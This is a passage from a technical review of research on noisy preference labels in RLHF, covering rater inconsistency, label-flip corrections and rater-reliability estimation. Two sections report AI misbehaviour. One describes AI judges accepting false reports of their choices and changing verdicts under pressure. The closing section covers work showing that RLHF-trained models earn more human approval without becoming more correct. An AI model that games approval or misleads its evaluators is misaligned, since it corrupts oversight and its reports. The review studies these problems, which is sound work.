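| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
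| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave general praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose one about Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page presented the rejected answer as the participant's own choice. That answer described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant seems to have accepted it uncritically, praising it as "specific and accurate" although the sun isn't in the night sky.

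### What an unnoticed swap shows

Wu argues that raters partly construct their preferences in response to how the task is presented. The experiment shows that people rarely check a recorded choice against the one they made, but it doesn't show that the first choice was careless. Someone can compare two answers properly, pick one for a good reason and then skim the next page, assuming it shows what they clicked. In 69 of the 182 unreported swaps (38%), the written reason drew on the original answer, so the participant had evidently read it and remembered something about it.

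The 91% figure may also include people who noticed the swap, or suspected a glitch, and said nothing. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer wasn't the one they had chosen; criticising the answer wasn't enough. Wu accepts that some people may have stayed silent, but argues that this makes no difference because the platform would collect the same wrong label.

On an ordinary platform, however, nobody swaps the choice, and the label is whatever the rater clicked. Wu separately studied how wrong labels affect reward models, but the swap experiment can't show how often wrong labels occur. Software faults sometimes cause them. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the favoured answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug only months after release, by inspecting the data by hand.

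Some of Wu's swaps may also have been hard to notice, because the two answers in a pair could differ by little more than a tenth of their text. The sample was small, and Wu's 95% confidence interval for undetected swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, assumes that the 200 trials were independent, even though each person supplied four of them. The real uncertainty is probably greater, but most swaps would almost certainly still go unreported in a larger sample.

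The participants' original choices are more direct evidence of how well they judged. They matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. If Wu's participants and the original raters each picked the better answer with the same probability p, independently of one another, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.561, \qquad p \approx 0.67$$

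The same calculation for 63% agreement gives a p of about 0.75, so the choices seem to carry some information, but not much. Part of the disagreement may come from the question, since HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Wu asked for the better answer. Showing people the same pairs again, without a swap, would reveal how much of their choice was guesswork. Wu leaves that test for future work.

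### Telling AI judges that they chose the other answer

Wu tried a similar deception on AI judges, using 15 language models from eight companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two answers and explained why, then received a calm but false message congratulating it on preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%.

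The models had an easier test than the people did, because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give their choice without reasons, four models accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false report.

Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu told the models, in effect, that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models, because a coding error had mixed pressure with a false report for the other two.

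An AI judge normally gives one verdict that nobody challenges, so these figures don't directly show how often its labels would be wrong. They are more relevant when the prompt reveals which answer someone prefers. A judge might reasonably defer to another opinion when two answers are nearly equal, but one that defers nine times out of ten adds little independent information. Models released since then may resist pressure better or worse.

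Wu reports that models were more likely to accept a false report when their original preference was weak, but the study counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label. A model can disagree with a human rater and still be sure of its choice, so the result is poor evidence about uncertain judgments.

### Opinions that people don't hold

Ghafouri and colleagues used no deception and looked for raters who contradicted themselves. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion to report. Later researchers found that people answer such questions anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Such non-attitudes carry no information about what a person values.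 In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, a PRISM participant scored the same accurate explanation about burying a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) at both 89 and 15, although that person may simply not have checked the explanation.

People can also form a preference while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference and say it still carries some information. A rater who would choose answer A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

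### How the researchers measured inconsistency

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold live conversations with language models and rate the replies. Participants rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a score from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this scale makes an individual's ratings noisier than a simple ranking would.

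Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. After excluding pairs in which the prompt, answer or model differed, they classified 44 of the 136 by hand. These 44 can't show how often people contradict themselves, because they were selected for their inconsistency.

Some of the 44 may not be repeat ratings at different times either. After the first exchange in a conversation, PRISM participants rated two new replies from the same model together, and the model could easily produce the same short greeting twice. Giving identical greetings different scores is still inconsistent, but it doesn't show that a participant's opinion changed from one day to the next.

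Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. An appendix gives a similar overall rate, 54.9%, but for 43,933 pairs instead of 683. Because participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, many of the extra pairs may be different answers to the same prompt. People are supposed to score those differently, so the 19.9% figure is safer to use.

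In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, from 0 to 100. No request was repeated, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar requests, including three pairs that they considered equivalent. Raters gave the two requests in a pair scores within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

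In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But raters as a whole scored the first about 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real difference. Raters were much more consistent on a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5% gave scores more than 30 points apart.

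### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To compare raters across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes such as child harm and privacy. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of random sets of the person's scores}}$$

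A low ratio means the person gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means those scores varied as much as they would in a random selection.

The 13.2-point difference in harm scores is the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, though the abstract describes it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The average for all raters lies midway between the two halves' averages, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

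Ghafouri and colleagues' headline figure for changed verdicts, 18.6% of requests, seems to add together the results of two opposite filters, unless their simulation left out some requests. They simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Out of 150 requests, 17 is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%.

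Verdicts also change more easily in this dataset than in most because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases. They aimed to take 64% of their requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in the panel can move a request across the line at 50. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the researchers had removed half the raters at random, but they don't report that comparison.

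The inconsistency ratio can also make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, then picked requests from across that range. Requests on one theme can therefore deserve very different scores. If a rater scores five requests on a theme at 10, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of harm, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 976. If random sets of this rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.98, and the rater looks almost random. Another rater with the same baseline scores the five requests at 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100. The variance is 14 and the ratio is 0.014, so this rater looks extremely consistent despite barely distinguishing mild requests from serious ones.

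This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Some people in the "inconsistent" half may have given lower average scores because they recognised the milder requests.

Removing them would then also remove a legitimate point of view. The raters judged how harmful a request is, not whether an answer is true, so there is no gold label to show that the stricter raters are right. Li and colleagues treat disagreement in PluriHarms as information about people's values. They found, for instance, that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated people gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a filter might not exclude any one demographic group, but it would still favour strict raters over lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether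 filtering on their measures would produce a better reward model.

Repeating the same items avoids the problem with themes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a rating job that costs $5,000. A rater who scores the same five requests at 10, 40, 60, 80 and 100 both times would easily pass this check.

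### Careful experts with different standards

Agreement between raters can also be low when all of them are qualified and careful. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and how clearly it stated the limits of what an AI can do.

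The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for setting limits to 0.295 for active listening, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about answers on ADHD, though the difference was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

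The scores for setting limits show that a firm standard can look like inattention. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A manager who saw only the scores might suspect straightlining. In an interview, Expert C said that they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and that few answers included this reminder. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4.

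Wu's experiment is a reason for some caution about these interviews, because people can sincerely explain choices they never made, and Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists only after the rating was over. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show whether they would repeat their scores. But anyone with the data can check Expert C's stated rule, because if Expert C followed it, the few answers Expert C scored highly should contain the reminder. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that experts can disagree this much but not that they usually do.

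The researchers also say that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later interpret higher harm scores as more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores of the three experts, so this psychiatrist may have considered the answers either the most dangerous or the safest. The evidence that the experts applied different standards is much clearer for setting limits, where the scores match the interviews.

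Averaging more experts would make the scores more stable. If one expert's reliability is ρ, the reliability of an average over k similar experts is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For setting limits, the reliability of one expert's ratings (ρ) is 0.087. Averaging three experts raises it to 0.22, and it would take 16 to reach 0.60, which the researchers consider good. But the average would combine two different rules about what a chatbot must tell its users, and a model trained on it might follow neither.

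Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, then keeping the ratings from each approach separate. A developer could also ask a narrower question, such as whether the answer includes a reminder that it comes from an AI. Experts A and C could probably agree on that, and the developer would then have to decide openly whether the reminder is necessary.

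## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Training fits a reward model's scores to how often raters choose one kind of answer over another. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether raters wrongly reject both kinds at the same rate, as with random slips, or wrongly favour one kind, as when they believe a persuasive falsehood.

### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, and every label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A wins in the recorded labels if a rater chose A and the label didn't flip, or if a rater chose B and it did:

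$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P), \qquad P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second equation shows that A's distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, A's share of the labels falls to 0.68. A stays ahead for any e below one half. The labels carry no information when e is exactly one half, and the order reverses when e is higher.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop in win rate from 80% to 68% cuts the reward lead from 1.39 to 0.75. The lead shrinks more when the preference is clear. If careful raters choose an answer 99% of the time, its win rate drops to 79.4% and its lead falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so the reward model scores a terrible answer as only moderately worse than a good one.

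Random flips also make the better answer harder to identify from a few labels. A majority vote of five labels is correct 94% of the time when each label is right with probability 0.8, but only 81% of the time when that probability is 0.68. Getting back to 94% takes 17 labels per pair, and hardly anyone collects that many. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that public datasets usually contain each pair only once. The reward model has to average over many similar pairs instead, which works as long as the mistakes on those pairs are random too.

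### Persuaded raters can reverse a preference

Now take a pair in which the wrong answer is the confidently worded one. A share q of raters check the facts and choose the correct answer. The rest don't check, and choose the confident answer with probability c. The correct answer then wins with probability

$$q + (1-q)(1-c)$$

With q at 0.3 and c at 0.8, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the wrong answer about 0.24 higher than the correct one. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour the wrong answer, which happens 66% of the time with 11 labels, 89% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001.

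Setting the probability above one half gives the share of raters who must check to keep the correct answer ahead:

$$1 - c + qc > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c - 0.5}{c}$$

Suppose raters who don't check choose a confidently worded wrong answer over the correct one with probability c. At c = 0.8, more than 37.5% of raters must check for the correct answer to be preferred more often than not. At c = 1, more than half must check. At c = 0.5, raters who don't check are choosing at random, so even a little checking keeps the correct answer ahead. These thresholds assume that checkers are always right. If they are right with probability a, the threshold becomes (c − 0.5)/(a + c − 1), which is about 43% for a = 0.9 and c = 0.8.

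Nobody has measured q and c for an ordinary preference dataset. The experiments on confident wording suggest that c is above one half for factual errors, but they mostly tested whether raters noticed errors, not which of two answers the raters chose.

Most datasets also contain pairs in which the confident answer is the correct one. With the same q and c, the correct answer wins 86% of the labels on those pairs (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8). Suppose the reward model can recognise both truth and confidence, and awards t points for truth and s points for confidence. Matching both win rates requires

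$$t + s = 1.82, \qquad t - s = -0.24$$

so truth is worth 0.79 points and confidence 1.03. If the two sorts of pair are equally common, 65% of all labels favour the correct answer, which looks like a usable signal. Yet a reward model trained on them would value confidence more than truth. One that couldn't tell which claims were true would learn only to value confidence.

### Swapping labels on purpose

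After the experiment on human raters, Wu ran one on reward models. Wu randomly swapped the labels of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on each version, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels. Wu did this with two networks: DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

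One measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Another was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scored the chosen answer higher. In curves Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it had fallen by 17.4 points and was no better than chance.

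The small fall in accuracy hides how many of the model's choices changed. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa picked a different answer from the version trained on uncorrupted labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from chance in training.

The figure for Gemma is higher than the formula for random flips suggests. Random flips multiply the margin on close pairs by 1 − 2e and shrink it even more on clear pairs, so a reward model that matched its labels exactly would lose half its margin at 25% corruption or sooner. Gemma may have kept larger margins than its labels justified. The fitted curve may also be inaccurate, since Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

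The swaps also came on top of errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels. The total error rate is less than the sum of the two rates, because swapping a wrong label corrects it. If a share b of the labels is already wrong and Wu swaps a share s, the total share of wrong labels is b + s − 2bs. DeBERTa's margin therefore halved when about 23% to 26% of all labels were wrong.

Wu reports that scores drifted towards length as more labels were swapped, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a rank correlation, which compares only their order. The Pearson figure rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 at 30%, then dropped to 0.15 at 50%, where the scores had bunched together near zero. So the drift is real but smaller than comparing 0.16 with 0.39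 implies. A model can't learn a preference for length from labels swapped half the time, so the ordering at 50% must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the network's state before training.

To see whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Using this uncorrupted model to pick answers improved the score by 0.335. Using a model trained at 50% corruption did no better than picking at random.

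Every corrupted model's own scores rose as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. This would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The judge had also learned from HH-RLHF's labels, so the experiment measures how far the chosen answers departed from the preferences in those labels, and is only weak evidence of whether the answers were true.

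Wu also compared swaps on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins and swaps on the 30% with the smallest. Swaps on close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks and changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts, compared with 23% for swaps on clear pairs.

The size of this effect is puzzling. If careful raters split 55 to 45 over a pair, reversing their labels produces a split of 45 to 55, which should do little harm, and much less than reversing a split of 95 to 5. Wu doesn't describe how the experiment measured the margins it used to select pairs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

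### Why accuracy can survive many random flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and found that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

The results of Shen and colleagues fit Wu's better than this suggests. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and randomly flipping fewer than half the labels shrinks the gap between the scores without reversing it. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities clustered closer to 0.5. They concluded that noise makes reward models less certain but does not reverse their predictions. Wu likewise found that DeBERTa's confident correct predictions disappeared at 50% corruption, while its confident wrong predictions did not become more common.

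"Held up" also overstates how well some of the reward models did. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, but random guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 95.4% of it would mean 66.8%, which preserves most of the lead over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would mean 55.2%, which preserves only about a quarter of that lead. The 78.9% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu used.

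Smaller margins do harm when they are no larger than the reward model's ordinary errors, because those errors then decide many of the comparisons. Otherwise, smaller margins needn't be a problem. In the last stage of RLHF, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty τ for moving away from the reference model, so a developer could compensate by lowering τ. Best-of-N selection wouldn't change, because the same answer would still have the highest score.

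Neither study tested mistakes that favour one kind of answer. The usual accuracy test would probably miss them too, because developers normally run it on a held-out part of the same dataset, with the same mistakes. On the pairs where persuaded raters chose the correct answer only 44% of the time, a reward model that always preferred the wrong answer would score 56%, compared with 44% for one that always preferred the correct answer.

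### Correcting the loss

If random flips shrink every preference by a known factor, training can reverse the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss. Let $L(A,B)$ be the ordinary loss on a pair when the label says that A beat B. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat{L}(A,B) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(A,B) - e\,L(B,A)}{1-2e}$$

It subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. Take a reward model that correctly scores A two points above B. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it has flipped. With e at 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a right label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are right, the average is

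$$0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 \approx 0.13$$

which is what clean labels would have given. The same cancellation works for any scores and any e below one half.

Label smoothing, an older fix, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other, which treats every label as only partly certain. This discourages extreme scores, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that it doesn't recover the clean loss on average.

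One experiment compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with the usual method of training a separate reward model. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment model provided the true scores, up to a maximum of 1. Before training, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs.

| Labels and loss | Result with DPO | Result with a reward model |
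|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both cases, but the task suited it. The researchers had flipped the labels at random, which met the method's main assumption, and the correct labels depended on a single, easily recognised quality.

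The correction can't restore lost information either. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. It also requires an estimate of the flip rate, e. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out pairs, but the labels on those pairs may contain the same mistakes.

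With persuaded raters, the correction makes things worse. It turns an observed win rate P′ back into a presumed true rate:

$$P = \frac{P' - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If the correct answer has won 44% of the labels and a developer assumes that 20% of labels were flipped at random, the corrected rate is 0.24/0.6, or 40%. The correction strengthens the raters' lean towards the confident answer, as if it were a genuine preference that noise had weakened.

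*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Its method learns to predict that rate from features of the pair, such as the lengths of the answers. In experiments with artificial flips at known rates, the predictions closely matched the true rates. In ordinary data, nobody knows which choices of a longer answer were mistakes and which came from people who wanted more detail, so a method that learns flip rates needs outside evidence to tell them apart.

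### Estimating which raters to trust

When several people label the same pairs, developers can try to give more weight to the better raters. Most methods for this derive from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors.

Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each verdict for each true verdict. A rater who often calls a tie when A is better has a large entry there. If T is the unknown true verdict on a pair and $y_j$ is rater j's verdict, then

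$$P(T = t \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto p_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $p_t$ is how common verdict t is overall and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the chance that rater j would give verdict $y_j$ if t were true.

At the start, neither the true verdicts nor the matrices are known. The method begins with a guess, such as the majority verdict on each pair, and calculates how often each rater agrees with it. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This procedure is called expectation-maximization (EM). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that if each rater's accuracy is the same for all verdicts, the model is equivalent to random label flips, with a separate flip rate for each rater.

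Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to preference pairs in their ICML paper, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) uses EM to estimate which response in each pair is better or whether the two are tied, and drops the ties. It also scores each rater's reliability as their average chance of giving the true verdict.

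RGPO then reduces the influence of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. It computes a consistency s, which is 1 when all raters who took a side chose the same one and 0 when their weighted votes split evenly. The pair's loss counts with weight

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which five equally reliable raters split three to two has a weight of 0.51. The disputed pair keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one, so the weighting is gentle. Using s directly would have cut the disputed pair's weight to 0.03, but in the researchers' tests that did no better than ordinary DPO.

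Huang, Zong and colleagues tried RGPO on two datasets with several ratings per pair. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, RGPO raised the win rate of a model based on Llama 3 8B from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. The win rate fell to 42.5% when they removed the reliability estimates, and to 45.4% when they removed only the weights. Estimating the verdicts therefore seems to matter more than weighting the pairs.

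Part of the benefit may come from discarding pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under a simple combination of the ratings. Dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence also raised the win rate, to 45.2%. But with Qwen2.5 7B as the base model, RGPO lowered DPO's Arena-Hard result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify who gave each rating. The researchers treated all the first-listed ratings as one rater's, all the second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. They argue that scoring really does differ between these positions, but a position's reliability score can't identify a careless person. Even in MultiPref, most of the raters with very low scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

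### When raters share a mistake

EM multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true verdict. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. Raters who fall for the same confident wording violate it, and their agreement can then lead the model to overestimate their accuracy.

Suppose five people label many pairs of answers, and in 60% of the pairs the correct answer is the more confident one. Two raters always choose the more confident answer, so they are right 60% of the time. The other three check the answers. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of all five gets 80% of the pairs right.

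EM can start from that vote. The table follows a version with a single accuracy for each rater.

| Raters | True accuracy | First estimate | Second | Third | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two who choose the confident answer | 60% | 79% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Three who check | 80% | 77% | 72% | 68% | 56% |

The two persuaded raters start slightly ahead because they always vote together, so the majority often sides with them. That increases their weight, which moves more of the estimated verdicts to their side. After the third estimate, they outweigh the three checkers even when all three agree. The final verdicts match the persuaded raters' choices, so trying to find the best raters has lowered accuracy by 20 points, to 60%.

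The estimate isn't an artifact of the starting point. Two independent raters who were each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of pairs, while these two agree on all of them. If errors are independent, the best explanation for perfect agreement is that both raters are always right, and more pairs with the same agreement would strengthen that conclusion.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives a formal example of the same weakness, with two types of item and two groups of workers. Majority voting again does better than the Dawid-Skene model, because it is less sensitive to false assumptions about the workers. But if three of the five raters followed confident wording, they would win every vote, and both methods would give the same wrong verdicts.

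RGPO's weights would add to the problem, because a pair on which every rater chose the same confidently stated falsehood would have a consistency of 1 and therefore the highest possible weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues say that their estimated preference isn't meant to be a single objectively correct answer. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but on factual questions the method needs information from outside the group of raters. Gold questions with plausible errors would provide it, because the two persuaded raters would fail them however often they agreed with each other.

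### Filtering and reversing doubtful labels

Developers who have only one label per pair can't compare raters, but they can look for suspicious pairs. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on a whole dataset, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. They report that reward models trained on only these pairs performed better despite having less data.

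To check whether the gap was informative, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. This supports the filter, although GPT-4 and the reward model could both favor the same surface features. The filter also ignores which answer scored higher. If the reward model scored the rejected answer much higher, the pair would stay in, even though its label might well be wrong.

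Other researchers have reversed suspicious labels instead of deleting the pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference harmed a reward model, and that reversing their labels improved its results on a validation set. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's judgments, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO improved a model more with the reversed labels than with the originals.

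These findings are hard to reconcile with Wu's result that swapping the labels of close pairs nearly destroys the signal. Perhaps the model contradicted many of the labels in these two studies, so reversing them made the data more consistent, while Wu's swaps made the data less consistent. That would explain the better scores even if the model was wrong about the facts. *Clean First, Align Later* acknowledges that without gold labels for preference data, researchers can judge a cleaning method only by how well models trained on the cleaned data perform.

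For some pairs, neither label would be right. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of HH-RLHF and found pairs in which both answers contained false or irrelevant information. The original raters could not reject both answers, so they had to choose arbitrarily or on a minor detail. Deleting such a pair makes more sense than correcting its label, but the gap between the two answers' scores may not reveal the problem, because one false answer can be much better written than the other.

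Filtering by score gap can also remove the pairs that train a reward model to score truth above confidence. In the earlier example, where truth was worth 0.79 points and confidence 1.03, the gap is 1.82 when the confident answer is correct and 0.24 when it is wrong. The filter would therefore delete the pairs where the confident answer is wrong first. Once those pairs were gone, the share of labels that favour the correct answer would have risen from 65% to 86%, so the dataset would look cleaner. But the correct answer would be the confident one in every remaining pair, and a reward model that scored only confidence would fit the labels as well as one that scored only truth.

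*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that when a reward model was trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, its loss quickly fell to almost zero and it learned surface patterns. *RLTHF* is designed to send hard pairs to human annotators instead of discarding them. This costs more than filtering, and it helps with factual errors only if the annotators have the time and knowledge to check which answer is true.

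## Models trained on approval become harder to check

If a reward model overrates persuasive wrong answers, a language model trained with it can earn higher rewards by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

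Wen and colleagues distinguish true correctness, human approval and the training reward. An answer is truly correct if careful people with unlimited time would judge it right, or if it would pass a full set of tests. It has human approval if a rater with limited time judges it right. The training reward, usually a reward model's score, is an automatic substitute for human approval, used because having people judge every answer during training would cost too much.

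A model can earn a high training reward for output that any rater would reject. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarizer that did well on an automatic measure while producing barely readable text. The problem is harder to notice when human approval rises along with the reward but correctness doesn't, because raters then report an improvement that hasn't happened.

### Reading questions and programs

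The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, so the raters could only skim the passage or search it for evidence.

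The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests.

Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They got $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading question, and up to $9 for a program. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written an answer. Nobody saw the same question twice.

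The researchers used Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, they trained one version with a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model, trained on votes on Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. They based this on a pilot in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

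### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three training runs, but correctness barely rose in any of them. The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are based on the same questions.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
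|---|---|---|---|
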